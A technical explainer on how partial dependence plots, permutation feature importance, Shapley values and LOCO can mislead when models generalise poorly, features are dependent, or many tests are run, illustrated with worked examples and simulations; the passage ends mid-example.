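# Explaining machine-learning models when they generalise poorly, their features are dependent, or many effects are tested

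## What post-hoc explanations compute and three conditions that undermine them

A machine-learning model is a function that takes measurements of a case, called features, and predicts a quantity, called the target. For example, a bank's model might take an applicant's income and debts and return a probability of default. A learning algorithm produces the model by searching for a function that fits the training data, a set of past cases whose targets are known. The analyst keeps other cases back as test data to measure how well the model generalises, meaning how well it predicts cases it was not fitted to.

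People can read some models directly. A linear regression, for example, has one coefficient for each feature, which is that feature's effect on the prediction. A random forest averages the output of many decision trees, and a neural network may contain millions of weights, so neither has such a coefficient. Post-hoc explanation methods describe a model after training, without changing it, and most require only feeding it altered inputs and observing the outputs. Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl's survey *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2020) dates the field's take-off to around 2015.

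*Machine Learning in Epidemiology* (2026) lists partial dependence plots and permutation feature importance among the most popular explanation techniques, and Shapley values are commonly used to explain single predictions.

### The calculations, on one small model

Suppose a café owner records ice-cream sales on four days and fits a linear model with two features, temperature in degrees and whether the day falls on a weekend (1) or not (0). The fitted model is

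$$\hat f = 10 + 2 \times \text{temperature} + 20 \times \text{weekend}.$$

| Day | Temperature | Weekend | Actual sales | Predicted sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold weekday | 10 | 0 | 35 | 30 |
| Hot weekday | 30 | 0 | 65 | 70 |
| Cold weekend day | 10 | 1 | 45 | 50 |
| Hot weekend day | 30 | 1 | 95 | 90 |

A partial dependence plot (PDP), which Jerome Friedman proposed in 2001, is a curve of the model's average prediction as one feature takes each value in turn for every data point. For feature $j$ and $n$ data points,

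$$\widehat{PD}_j(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \hat f\big(x,\; x^{(i)}_{-j}\big),$$

where $x^{(i)}_{-j}$ stands for the other features of data point $i$, left as they were. To get the café's curve at 10 degrees, set the temperature to 10 on all four days and average the predictions: two weekdays at 30 and two weekend days at 50 give 40. At 30 degrees the average is 80. The curve climbs by 2 sales per degree, which is the model's coefficient, as it must be for a linear model.

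Permutation feature importance (PFI) is the rise in the model's error when one feature's values are shuffled across data points. Leo Breiman introduced it for random forests, also in 2001. With $L$ for the loss, meaning the penalty for a wrong prediction, and $\tilde x_j$ for the shuffled values,

$$\widehat{PFI}_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[L\big(y^{(i)}, \hat f(\tilde x^{(i)}_j, x^{(i)}_{-j})\big) - L\big(y^{(i)}, \hat f(x^{(i)})\big)\Big].$$

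Take squared error as the loss. The café model misses by 5 on every day, so its mean squared error is 25. Now swap the temperatures of the two weekdays and leave the weekend days alone. The model predicts 70 for a day that sold 35 and 30 for a day that sold 65, and the mean squared error jumps to 625. Other shuffles give other numbers, which is why software repeats the shuffle and averages. Over all possible orders the error averages 825 for temperature and 225 for the weekend feature, so the importances are 800 and 200. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, give the general result behind these figures: for a linear model fitted by least squares, the expected importance, summed over the data points, is $2\hat\beta_j^2\sum_i (x_{ij}-\bar x_j)^2$, where $\hat\beta_j$ is the feature's coefficient and $\bar x_j$ its average. For temperature that comes to $2 \times 4 \times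 400 = 3200$, or 800 per day. (An analyst would normally compute PFI on test data. The example reuses the four training days to keep the sums short.)

The Shapley value works on one prediction at a time. It comes from the theory of cooperative games, where it divides a payout among players. SLDS LMU's *Shapley Values for Local Explanations*, lecture slides from a statistics group in Munich, set up the translation: the features are the players, the prediction is the payout, and a feature that has not yet joined the game is averaged out in the way a PDP averages out the other features. A feature's Shapley value is its share of the prediction, averaged over all orders in which the features could be revealed:

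$$\phi_j = \frac{1}{p!}\sum_{\tau}\Big[\hat f_{S_j^\tau \cup \{j\}} - \hat f_{S_j^\tau}\Big].$$

Here $p$ is the number of features, $\tau$ runs over the $p!$ possible orders, $S_j^\tau$ is the set of features that come before $j$ in that order, and $\hat f_S$ is the average prediction when only the features in $S$ have their actual values. The same SLDS LMU slide series gives an equivalent version that sums over subsets instead of orders and weights each subset $S$ by $|S|!\,(p-|S|-1)!/p!$.

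The café model predicts 90 sales for the hot weekend day, against an average prediction of 60, so there are 30 sales to divide between the two features. Revealing the temperature first raises the average prediction from 60 to 80, and revealing the weekend then adds 10. In the opposite order, the weekend adds 10 and the temperature 20. The orders agree because the model adds its two effects. If the model also predicted 20 extra sales on hot weekend days only, the orders would disagree. The temperature would contribute 25 when revealed first and 30 when revealed second, and its Shapley value would be the average, 27.5. The weekend's would be 17.5.

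### Describing the model and learning about the world

Every number above describes the formula $10 + 2 \times \text{temperature} + 20 \times \text{weekend}$, but the café owner probably wants to know how temperature and sales are related in reality. The real-world relation between features and target that produced the data is called the data-generating process, and the fitted model at best approximates it. In the doctoral thesis *Model-Agnostic Interpretable Machine Learning*, Molnar (2022) calls these methods "descriptive statistics" of models. Similarly, *Permutation feature importance*, in the documentation of the software library scikit-learn, states that the drop in a model's score indicates how much the model depends on the feature.

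Molnar, Freiesleben and colleagues (2023), in *Relating the Partial Dependence Plot and Permutation Feature Importance*, make the second kind of knowledge precise by defining a ground-truth version of each method, which applies the same calculation to the true function $f(x) = E[Y \mid X = x]$, the average target among all cases with feature values $x$. If the café's four recorded sales figures are those true averages, the true partial dependence curve runs from 40 to 80, like the model's, but the Shapley values differ. Hot weather then adds 30 sales on a weekday and 50 on a weekend day, whereas the model adds 40 on both, so temperature's true share on the hot weekend day is 22.5, not 20. The owner could not tell from the outputs that the partial dependence curve matches the truth and the Shapley value does not. Outside simulations nobody knows $f$, so nobody can run this comparison directly.

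People nevertheless want the second kind of knowledge, often because it was the reason for building the model. Allen, Gan and Zheng (2023) observe in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Discovery* that researchers increasingly use these techniques to generate new findings in fields such as genomics and radiology, although most of the techniques were not necessarily designed for that. They add that a post-hoc interpretation is accurate only if both the model and the secondary analysis used to explain it capture the data-generating process.

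Molnar, Freiesleben and colleagues give the example of an imagined researcher who studies heart disease in a public dataset of 918 patients. She compares three kinds of model by their Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the actual outcome. A random forest scores 0.125, a logistic regression 0.130 and a single decision tree 0.258. She picks the forest, fits it on 60 per cent of the data and uses the rest to explain it. The slope of one segment of the electrocardiogram, the type of chest pain and the cholesterol level come out as most important, and the predicted risk rises with age, with a small bump near 55. These results match her intuition, but she still cannot tell whether the bump reflects heart disease or only the particular forest and the sample it was fitted to.

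A PDP can be read causally, because the analyst changes a feature and observes how the prediction changes, but *Partial Dependence Plot (PDP)*, a chapter of Molnar's textbook on interpretability, limits that reading to the model and excludes the real world. A well-known medical model predicted that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. This pattern was in the data because hospitals treated asthma patients earlier and more aggressively with antibiotics, but the model had no feature that recorded this treatment. An explanation of that model could be faithful to both the model and the records and still be dangerous as medical advice.

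### Three conditions under which the description misleads

The simplest case is a model that predicts badly. The formulas for the PDP and the Shapley value do not contain the target $y$. If the café changed its menu and the model's forecasts became useless, its partial dependence curve, computed over the same days, would still climb by 2 sales per degree. PFI does use the target, but it measures how much the model's error rises, however large that error already is. In the heart-disease comparison, an explanation of the decision tree would have described a model that predicted slightly worse than a constant forecast: the tree's Brier score was 0.258, while giving every patient a 50 per cent chance scores 0.25. A model can also predict its training data very well because it has memorised them, and then fail on new cases.

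Dependent features can make explanations misleading even when the model predicts well. Features are dependent when the value of one carries information about another, as height does about weight. Hooker and Mentch give the example of a model that includes both gender and pregnancy status, where shuffling pregnancy status means evaluating the model on pregnant men as often as on pregnant women. If the data contain fifty men and fifty women, and ten of the women are pregnant, a random shuffle assigns about five of the ten pregnancies to men. The PDP's value for "pregnant" is computed with all fifty men set to pregnant. The training data contain no pregnant men, so the model's output for them is extrapolation, a prediction at a combination of feature values with little or no training data nearby. The café data don't have this problem because both temperatures occur on both kinds of day. The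 effect also depends on the model. Hooker and Mentch contend that explanations mislead only when correlated features are combined with a flexible learning method, and their formula for linear models holds whatever the correlation.

Running many tests produces false findings by chance alone. If one person tosses a coin five times, five heads would be mildly surprising. If twenty people do the same, there is a 47 per cent chance that at least one of them gets five heads, and this would not be evidence of that person's talent. Importance scores behave the same way, because a useless feature will sometimes get a positive score by luck. A significance test at the 5 per cent level flags a useless feature one time in twenty, so with independent tests on twenty useless features, the probability of at least one false positive is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, about 64 per cent. Real datasets often have hundreds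 of features, and an analyst who reports only the ones that passed has hidden the number of attempts from the reader, perhaps without meaning to.

### Where the diagnosis comes from

Statisticians knew each of these problems separately, some of them for decades. Molnar and colleagues brought them together in a paper on the pitfalls of model-agnostic interpretation, released in 2020 and revised in 2021, which is also a chapter of Molnar's thesis. Besides the three conditions, the paper covers interactions between features, unmeasured uncertainty and unjustified causal claims, and it pairs each pitfall with remedies and open questions. It focuses mainly on methods that describe a model's average behaviour, such as the PDP and PFI, but many of the warnings also apply to explanations of single predictions.

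The 2020 survey by Molnar and colleagues discusses some of the same problems more briefly, in a list of challenges for the field. They identify two difficulties with dependent features. Permutation produces data points outside the distribution, and when features share information, it is hard to tell which of them deserves the credit. They also warn that p-hacking, the practice of trying analyses until one gives a significant result, could reappear in interpretability. They point out that most importance methods do not adjust for multiple testing, which they call "a classic mistake in a statistical analysis".

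The third and current edition of Molnar's *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2025) adds warning boxes and a closer look at correlations in its data examples. In a new chapter, *Goals of Interpretability*, Molnar advises readers to evaluate the model's performance before deciding what the interpretation is for. In the chapter on partial dependence, he calls the assumption of independent features the biggest issue with the method and gives the example of a two-metre person who weighs less than 50 kilograms. In *Permutation Feature Importance*, he discusses drawing replacement values that fit the other features, and acknowledges that this can be harder than the original prediction task.

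The dependence problem has partial remedies but no settled solution. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) opens with shuffled datasets that contain retired children and people who finished high school before they were born, then proposes new ways to restrict the shuffle.

### The order of the checks

The conditions depend on one another, which suggests an order of work. Testing the model on new data comes first because it takes little effort and because, if the model predicts no better than a simple average, there is little point in asking which features it relies on. Next, the analyst should check whether the features depend on one another before choosing an explanation method, since this determines whether an ordinary shuffle is harmless. If they do, the analyst has to decide which question to ask, because a marginal method, which replaces a feature's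 values without regard to the other features, and a conditional method, which draws replacements that fit them, can give different answers about the same model, and both can be right. The correction for multiple tests is calculated last, when the full count of features, models and methods is known, but the analyst should decide to make it at the start, before anyone has seen which features ranked highest.

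## Checking that a model generalises before explaining it

A model can predict new cases badly because it underfits or overfits. An underfitted model is too rigid to represent the relation in the data, such as a straight line fitted to a curve, so it predicts even its training data badly. An overfitted model is so flexible that it fits chance patterns in the training sample as well as the relation, so it predicts its training data very well and new data much worse.

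For squared error, the distance between a model and the truth has an exact expression. With $f$ for the true function, $\hat f$ for the model and $\sigma^2$ for the variance of the noise, the expected error on a new case is

$$E\big[(Y - \hat f(X))^2\big] = \sigma^2 + E\big[(f(X) - \hat f(X))^2\big].$$

No model can remove $\sigma^2$. The last term is the excess risk, the gap between the model's expected error and that of the best possible predictor. It is also the average squared distance between the model and the function the analyst wants to learn about, so it limits how well the model can stand in for the data-generating process. Ewald (2024) also considers a model a viable stand-in particularly when its generalisation error is small.

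Test data measure only the sum of the noise in the target and the model's own error. An error of 30 could therefore come from a perfect model of a noisy target or a poor model of a noise-free one. *Pitfalls to Avoid when Interpreting Machine Learning Models* (Molnar, König and colleagues, 2020) lists bad generalisation as its first pitfall and notes that the best achievable error is usually unknown, so analysts can't declare a model optimal in absolute terms and can only compare it with other models.

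### Three models of a known function

A simulation gets round this, because its designer knows the true function. The revised version of the pitfalls paper, in Molnar's thesis, uses three features and the target

$$Y = X_1^2 + X_2 - 5X_1X_2 + \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim N(0, 5).$$

The third feature has no effect. SLDS-LMU's *Pitfalls and Best Practices*, a set of lecture slides on the same example, gives each feature a uniform distribution between −3 and 3. The averages of $X_1$ and $X_2$ are therefore 0 and the average of $X_1^2$ is 3, so the true partial dependence curve is the parabola $x_1^2$ for $X_1$, the line $3 + x_2$ for $X_2$, and flat at 3 for $X_3$.

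Molnar and colleagues fitted a linear regression, a random forest and a support vector machine, which here builds a smooth function from similarities between cases.

| Model | Training error | Test error | Partial dependence curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | High | High | Straight lines, so no parabola for $X_1$ |
| Random forest | Low | Much higher than in training | Noisy, above all near the ends of each feature's range |
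| Support vector machine | Low | Low | Closest to the true curves |

In this example the errors and the curves agree, so an analyst who could see only the errors would have picked the right model to explain. Of the two models that fail, the forest is more likely to mislead, because its training error makes it look like a good model and its curves have bumps that an analyst could easily mistake for thresholds in the real relation.

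The linear model misses nearly all of the true function's variation, yet it can still get two of the three partial dependence curves right. The true function has a variance of about 235, of which the product term $-5X_1X_2$ supplies 225. The best possible linear model, $3 + X_2$, lowers the error by only 3 compared with always predicting the average. Its curves for $X_2$ and $X_3$ still match the true ones exactly, because the product term vanishes from all three true curves when the other feature is averaged out. A model fitted to 100 training cases would be less accurate, since its slope for $X_2$ would vary between samples with a standard deviation of about 1.2, which is more than the true slope of 1.

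The PFI scores for the true function are about 464 for $X_1$, 456 for $X_2$ and 0 for $X_3$. For the best straight-line model, they are 0, 6 and 0. An analyst who explained that model would report that $X_1$ doesn't matter, although it is the most important feature in the simulation. *A Generalized Variable Importance Metric and Estimator* (2022) reports a case where this happened. The target was $X_1 + 2X_1^2 + 2X_2$ plus noise, and a linear model failed to identify the importance of $X_1$ because it had no squared term.

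### Twenty features of pure noise

Overfitting can also make two sound methods contradict each other. Molnar and colleagues generated 20 independent, uniformly distributed features and a target unrelated to any of them. On such data, no model can predict better than the target's average. They trained a boosted-tree model, which adds up many decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. With default settings and a small training set, the model overfitted.

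They computed two importance scores. One was PFI on test data. The other was SHAP importance, which averages the absolute size of a feature's Shapley values over many cases:

$$I_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big|\phi_j^{(i)}\big|.$$

In the café model, for example, the temperature moves every day's forecast 20 sales away from the average and the weekend moves it 10, so their SHAP importances are 20 and 10. The actual sales do not enter the calculation. (Molnar and colleagues used the marginal form of Shapley values.)

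On the noise data, SHAP importance picked out the features that the model used, while PFI found all 20 irrelevant. Both results are correct, and a short calculation shows why PFI had to come out that way. Because the target is unrelated to the features, the model's expected error on new cases is

$$E\big[(Y - \hat f(X))^2\big] = \mathrm{Var}(Y) + E\big[(\hat f(X) - E[Y])^2\big].$$

Because the features are independent of each other, shuffling one of them doesn't change the distribution of the cases. The predictions vary as much as before, so the right-hand side is unchanged. The expected PFI is therefore zero for every feature and any model, however strongly the model's predictions depend on that feature. Individual scores will scatter around zero by chance.

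The same formula shows that the model predicts worse than a constant. Always predicting $E[Y]$ gives an error of $\mathrm{Var}(Y)$, and the boosted trees' error is larger by the variance of their predictions. Comparing the two errors before computing any importance would have shown that there was no relation for the model to reveal.

Which score to report depends on what the reader wants to know. A scientist who wants to know which measurements help to predict a disease needs PFI on test data, which correctly shows that none of them help if they are all noise. A bank's auditor may instead want to know whether the lending model uses an applicant's postcode. If it does, applicants get different decisions because of their postcodes, even if the postcode has no predictive value. Test-data PFI could miss this, so the auditor needs SHAP importance or another measure of how far the prediction moves.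 *Permutation Feature Importance*, a chapter of Molnar's textbook, gives the related case of someone who wants to know how robust a model's output is when people manipulate the features, and who therefore has no use for a score based on accuracy. It adds that importance based on accuracy and importance based on changes in the prediction correlate strongly when the model generalises well, so the choice matters most for models that generalise poorly.

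### Why training data reward memorised noise

The calculation above assumed that the target was unrelated to the model's predictions. On training data this fails even if the features are useless, because the learning algorithm fitted the predictions to those very target values. When the features are independent of each other, PFI under squared error reduces to

$$PFI_j = 2\big[\mathrm{Cov}(Y, \hat f(X)) - \mathrm{Cov}(Y, \hat f(\tilde X_j, X_{-j}))\big],$$

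where the covariance measures how closely predictions and targets move together. Memorisation creates covariance on the training cases, and the shuffle destroys it.

Suppose the café owner also records the number of the first bus each morning, and it differs on each of the four days. A lookup model stores each bus number with that day's sales. Given a new number, it predicts the sales stored with the closest one. Its training error is 0. Shuffling the bus numbers makes the model predict a random day's sales for each day, which raises the mean squared error to 1050 on average, twice the variance of the four sales figures. The training PFI of the bus number is therefore 1050, compared with 800 for temperature in the linear model. On new days the bus number is unrelated to sales, so its expected PFI is 0. If sales on those days are distributed like the recorded sales, the lookup model's mean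 squared error is again about 1050, while a constant forecast of 60 would give 525.

*Feature Importance*, a chapter in an earlier edition of Molnar's textbook, trains a support vector machine on 200 cases with 50 random features. Many features look important on the training data, but on test data nearly all the scores are close to one, the ratio at which shuffling a feature leaves the error unchanged. The 2022 simulation mentioned above, from *A Generalized Variable Importance Metric and Estimator*, used 100 cases, two thirds of them for training, and added useless predictors to the two real ones. Once the model overfitted, importances calculated from training error were biased, especially for the useless predictors, and could be too high or too low.

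Overfitting does not always change the ranking of features, though. In *PFI*, a student chapter supervised at the University of Munich, Dankers tested boosted trees on four uncorrelated features that all mattered. With a well-tuned model, the ratios ran from about 1 to 2.4 on test data and from 1.1 to 4 on training data, with the features in the same order. When Dankers made the model overfit, the test ratios hardly changed and the training ratios spread much wider, but the order again stayed the same. *Measuring the Driving Forces of Predictive Performance* (2022), a paper on credit scoring, divides a model's performance score among its features and finds something similar. When overly deep trees caused the overfitting, performance fell sharply from training to test data, but the features' relative contributions stayed close. These simulations had three or four features. With dozens of useless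 features, there are many more chances for one the model has memorised to rank above a real one, so the ranking deserves less trust.

The built-in importance score of tree models has the same weakness, and software often reports it by default. It adds up how much each split on a feature reduces impurity (the spread of the target within the resulting groups) on the training cases. *Integrating Random Forests and Generalized Linear Models for Improved Accuracy and Interpretability* (2023) shows that this amounts to measuring the fit on the data used to grow the tree. Features with many distinct values gain most because they offer more places to split. According to scikit-learn's worked example on the subject, the scores can be high even for features that do not predict the target, if the model has the capacity to overfit with them.

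The remedy is again to use separate data. *Unbiased Measurement of Feature Importance in Tree-Based Methods* (2019) brings test cases into the impurity calculation and proves that a feature with no predictive power then scores zero in expectation. A random forest already provides such cases, because each tree trains on a sample drawn with replacement, which leaves out 36.8 per cent of the cases on average. Loecher points out that these "out-of-bag" cases can serve as a validation set.

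Training data are still the right choice for finding out what a model has learned to use, and Dankers assigns them to that purpose. The earlier edition of Molnar's textbook argued for both kinds of data and left the choice to the reader. The current edition recommends unseen data for PFI, and SHAP importance or a score computed from the PDP for finding the features a model uses. This is the better advice, because a training PFI mixes the model's reliance on a feature with the amount of noise it memorised. The training score is still useful next to the test score. A feature that scores high on training data and near zero on test data may well be causing the overfitting, and the analyst can remove it and retrain the model.

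### Running the check

In *How to avoid machine learning pitfalls*, a guide for academic researchers, Lones (2021) says that mistakes in machine-learning practice are common and stresses the need for rigorous comparisons.

With plenty of data, the analyst sets aside a random part, perhaps a fifth or a third, before fitting anything, and later uses this hold-out set to compute both the test error and the PFI. This works badly with 50 cases, because a fifth of them is only ten, and one more mistake raises a classifier's error rate by ten percentage points.

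Cross-validation uses the data more fully. The analyst divides the cases into, say, five parts, trains on four, tests on the fifth, and rotates until each part has been the test set once. Every case gets a prediction from a model that was not trained on it. To compute PFI in the same procedure, the analyst shuffles the feature within each test part, records the rise in error, and averages over the parts. In small samples the result still depends on how the cases were divided, so Molnar and colleagues recommend repeating the procedure with new divisions. They also note that the rigorous theory of cross-validation is still an open problem, although its behaviour in practice is familiar.

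Tuning needs one more layer. Most learning algorithms have settings, such as the depth of the trees, and analysts choose them by trying many and keeping the best. Imagine 20 settings of a classifier on a target that is a coin toss, with 100 test cases. Each setting has an expected accuracy of 50 per cent with a standard error of 5 points. If the settings err independently, the best of the 20 will score about 59 per cent on average, and the analyst will explain a model of nothing. Nested resampling prevents this by keeping the choice and the test apart:

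1. Divide the data into five outer parts and put one aside.
2. Run an ordinary cross-validation on the other four and pick the setting with the lowest error.
3. Train with that setting on all four parts, and test on the part put aside.
4. Repeat for each outer part and average the five test errors.

The price is computation. Ten settings and five inner parts mean 51 models for each outer part, or 255 in all.

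The resulting error is hard to interpret without two others computed on the same splits of the data. The first is the error of a constant predictor, such as the average of the training targets, which shows whether the model has found anything. In the three-feature simulation, it would show that the linear regression improved on the constant by only 3 out of 235. A model that does no better than the constant gives no grounds for conclusions about the world. One that does only slightly better is harder to judge, because weak models can still carry information.

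Comparing a complex model with a simple, interpretable one shows whether the complexity is necessary. Molnar and colleagues advise starting with linear models, small decision trees or generalised additive models, which add up one smooth curve per feature, and accepting more complexity only if the gain in accuracy is both significant and relevant. They cite cases without such a gain, including one in which random forests, boosting and neural networks failed to outperform logistic regression at predicting abnormal fetal growth. The heart-disease comparison in the previous section looks similar. The forest's Brier score was only 0.005 better than that of logistic regression, whose coefficients the researcher could have read directly. Before picking the forest, she should decide whether that improvement justifies relying on a post-hoc explanation.

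A model can also be too simple. A generalised additive model without a product term would reproduce all three true curves in the simulation but leave 225 of the 235 units of variance unexplained. The 2020 version of the pitfalls paper therefore recommends including flexible models among the candidates. If a flexible model has a much lower test error than a simple one, that is evidence that the simple one underfits and a reason to look for interactions or curvature.

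### Test scores under changed conditions

All these procedures draw the test cases from the same pool as the training cases, so they estimate the model's error only on cases of that kind. Even when the estimate is accurate, the explanation can fail for other kinds of cases.

In the three-feature simulation, a partial dependence plot (PDP) can mislead even when the model is perfect. With $X_1$ spread evenly between −3 and 3, the partial dependence curve for $X_2$ is $3 + x_2$, which rises. If the next batch of cases has $X_1$ spread evenly between 0 and 3, the relation between features and target is unchanged and the model still predicts as well as any model could. But $X_1$ now averages 1.5, so the slope for $X_2$ becomes $1 - 5 \times 1.5 = -6.5$ and the curve falls steeply. A reader who relied on the old plot would get the direction of the effect wrong. The PDP averages over the other features,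 so it holds only for populations in which those features are distributed as they were in the data used to make the plot.

In other cases the relation itself changes. The model that predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients with asthma would have passed a test on held-out patients from the same hospitals, because the asthma patients among them had received the same intensive treatment. If doctors used the model to send asthma patients home, those patients would no longer get that treatment and the pattern would disappear. Molnar notes in the thesis that models can learn harmful, non-causal relationships that performance on test data might not reveal.

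A random split cannot detect either change, since it spreads every hospital and every year evenly over both sides. Holding out whole groups works better. To explain a model meant for next year's loan applicants, the analyst can train on the earlier years and test on the latest one. To make a claim about hospitals in general, the analyst can leave out entire hospitals and recompute the curves and importances there. *Measuring the Driving Forces of Predictive Performance* names a shift in the features' distributions as a separate cause of a gap between training and test scores, so a drop on the held-out group need not mean the model is too flexible. Comparing the group's feature distributions with those of the training data helps to distinguish the causes. Such a test covers only the changes that the held-out group contains. For example, historical records of asthma patients who all received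 intensive care could not have shown what happens without it.

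## Explaining weak or unstable models

A model that predicts only slightly better than a constant forecast may have captured a weak relation well or a strong relation badly. Suppose the target is $2X_1 + X_2$ plus noise with variance 95, where $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent features with variance 1. Even the true function explains only 5 per cent of the target's variance. A linear regression fitted to 10,000 cases estimates each coefficient with a standard error of about 0.1, so it almost always ranks $X_1$ above $X_2$, although its predictions are poor. With 50 cases, the standard error is about 1.4, and $X_2$ gets the larger coefficient in about three samples out of ten.

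These two regressions differ in their excess risk, which is about 0.03 with 10,000 cases and about 6 with 50. The latter is more than the 5 units of variance that the features explain. Low accuracy by itself therefore doesn't disqualify an explanation. However, analysts can measure the accuracy but not the excess risk.

### Removing cases and removing features

Medical researchers usually expect a model to be accurate before they discuss its important features. In *Validity of Feature Importance in Low-Performing Machine Learning for Tabular Biomedical Data*, Lee, Baruzzo and colleagues (2024) tested this expectation by weakening random forests in two ways and checking how much the feature rankings changed.

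They measured accuracy by the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This curve plots the share of positive cases that a classifier correctly flags against the share of negative cases that it wrongly flags, as the threshold for flagging changes. The area equals the probability that a random positive case gets a higher score than a random negative one. If two sick patients score 0.9 and 0.4 and two healthy ones score 0.6 and 0.1, the sick patient scores higher in three of the four sick-healthy pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1.

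Each of the three synthetic datasets had 10,000 cases and 20 independent features. A case was positive if a weighted sum of its features passed a threshold, and the weights were proportional to 1, 2, 3, ..., 20, so the true ranking was known. Lee and colleagues then either repeatedly halved the number of cases or removed features one at a time, starting with the most important. At each step they trained forests on 100 bootstrap samples (samples drawn with replacement) and compared the average ranking with the one from the full dataset.

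Removing cases changed the feature ranking slowly as long as the AUC stayed above roughly 0.8, and quickly below that. Removing features left the ranking of the remaining ones stable even at an AUC between 0.6 and 0.7. For example, forests trained on 10 cases reached an AUC of 0.68, but their importance scores varied so much that no clear order emerged. Forests trained on all the cases but only ten features reached 0.62, yet most neighbouring features in the ranking had clearly different scores.

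Lee and colleagues explain this with a probability argument for binary features. To learn that one feature outweighs another, a model needs cases that have exactly one of the two, and in which the other features bring the sum so close to the threshold that which of the two is present decides the label. They approximate the share of cases close enough to the threshold as the difference between the two weights. With 20 features and weights that add up to 1, features next to each other in the ranking differ in weight by 1/210. A dataset of 10,000 cases would then contain about 48 useful ones, and a dataset of 100 would contain fewer than one on average. Deleting other features from the table doesn't change the labels, so the number of useful cases stays the same.

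In the six real datasets, which had 198 to 1,569 cases each, rankings moved further from the original as the AUC fell, whichever way the researchers weakened the model. Removing features changed the rankings less than removing cases in three datasets and more in the other three. Only two of these differences were statistically significant, with removing features worse for inflammatory bowel disease and better for heart abnormalities. Correlated features are a likely reason for the mixed results. When Lee and colleagues took out correlated features beforehand, 16 of 20 comparisons shifted in favour of removing features. In the journal version, Baruzzo and Di Camillo (2025) report stable rankings under feature removal in real data too, but with four real datasets instead of six. Since the earlier results differed so much between datasets, the stronger claim may partly reflect the new selection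 of datasets.

The experiment is also limited by its use of impurity-based importance scores, which have the biases described in the previous section. It used the full model's ranking as the reference. On real data that ranking may itself be wrong, so there the experiment measures stability rather than correctness. If features are correlated, removing one also changes how much the others matter, so a changed ranking is not necessarily an error.

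The threshold of 0.8 doesn't apply to other data either. The synthetic labels contained no noise, so with all 20 features the best possible AUC was 1, and any shortfall came from the model. In a noisy medical dataset the best possible AUC might be 0.75. A model that reaches 0.74 there could have a trustworthy ranking, while one that reaches 0.85 where 0.99 is possible might not.

### Three parts of the excess risk

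Paillard, Reyero Lobo and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations*, put the excess risk at the centre of their theory of importance scores. Following earlier work in learning theory, they split it into three parts:

$$\mathcal{E} = \mathcal{E}_{\text{app}} + \mathcal{E}_{\text{est}} + \mathcal{E}_{\text{opt}}.$$

The approximation error $\mathcal{E}_{\text{app}}$ is the gap between the true function and the best function that the chosen kind of model can represent. For the straight-line model in the previous section's three-feature simulation, it is 232 regardless of sample size. The estimation error $\mathcal{E}_{\text{est}}$ comes from training on a finite sample, since a different sample would have produced a different model. The optimisation error $\mathcal{E}_{\text{opt}}$ comes from randomness in training. For instance, a neural network starts from random weights,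 so two runs on the same data can produce different models.

An analyst can check for each part of the error separately. Comparing the model with a more flexible one, as in the previous section, shows whether the approximation error is large. For the estimation error, Lee and colleagues suggest removing some of the cases and measuring the accuracy again. If accuracy falls only when many cases are removed, the model probably lacks informative features rather than cases. The straight-line model would also pass this check, so the comparison with a more flexible model is still needed. Retraining on the same data with different random seeds shows the optimisation error. A model that passes all these checks is probably close to the best that its features allow.

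Paillard and colleagues work out what the excess risk does to leave-one-covariate-out importance (LOCO), the rise in error when the analyst removes a feature and trains the model again without it. LOCO subtracts the error of the full model from the error of the reduced one, and each of these exceeds its own minimum by its own excess risk. With $\mathcal{E}^{-j}$ for the excess risk of the model without feature $j$, $\psi_j$ for the true importance and $\hat\psi_j$ for the estimate,

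$$\hat\psi_j - \psi_j = \mathcal{E}^{-j} - \mathcal{E} + O_P(n^{-1/2}).$$

The last term is the chance error from a finite test set, which shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of cases. In earlier theoretical work, Williamson and colleagues assumed that the excess risk shrinks faster than this and can be ignored. Paillard and colleagues argue that this assumption is unrealistic for neural networks and random forests with many features, and that the excess risk is therefore usually the main source of error.

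### Averaging models or averaging scores

One remedy for unstable scores is to train several models. The analyst can then average the models' importance scores, or average their predictions and explain the averaged model. The two methods give different results because squared error is not linear. Suppose the café's true expected sales on some day are 90 and two models predict 80 and 100. Each model has a squared error of 100, so the average error is 100, but the averaged prediction is 90, which has an error of 0.

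Averaging scores makes them less variable but leaves their bias in place, because every model in the average still has its own excess risk. For LOCO with squared error, and $B$ models whose outputs have a pairwise correlation of $\rho$, Paillard and colleagues derive

$$\hat\psi^{\text{ens}} - \psi = \big(\hat\psi^{\text{sub}} - \psi\big)\Big(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{B}\Big) + O_P(n^{-1/2}),$$

where $\hat\psi^{\text{ens}}$ is the importance computed from the averaged model and $\hat\psi^{\text{sub}}$ is the average of the separate scores.

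Suppose a feature's true LOCO importance is 5, and the excess risk is 10 for each full model and 6 for each reduced one. A single score then averages $5 + 6 - 10 = 1$, and taking the mean of many scores does not change this. Averaging ten models with a correlation of 0.3 instead makes the factor in the formula 0.37, which shrinks the bias from −4 to about −1.5 and gives an importance of about 3.5. Even infinitely many models would raise it only to 3.8, because the errors they share do not average out. The formula also requires the full and reduced models to have the same squared bias. Averaging does not fix a model that is too simple, since the average of many straight lines is still a straight line and cannot fit a curve.

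PFI gains much less from averaging the models, because it evaluates the same model before and after the shuffle, so the excess risk largely cancels. With independent features and squared error, the covariance formula in the previous section is linear in the model's predictions, so the expected PFI of the averaged model is exactly the average of the separate PFIs. This linearity also helps to explain why weak models can rank features correctly. A model that has learned only half of every effect gets half of every PFI score, which leaves the order unchanged, but the order can change if the model has learned some effects better than others. Conditional feature importance (CFI), which replaces a feature with a draw that fits the other features, behaves like PFI here.

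The experiments agree with this. Paillard and colleagues used three standard test functions with 20 features, 512 cases and as much noise as signal. One of them was

$$Y = 10\sin(\pi X_0 X_1) + 20(X_2 - 0.5)^2 + 10X_3 + 5X_4,$$

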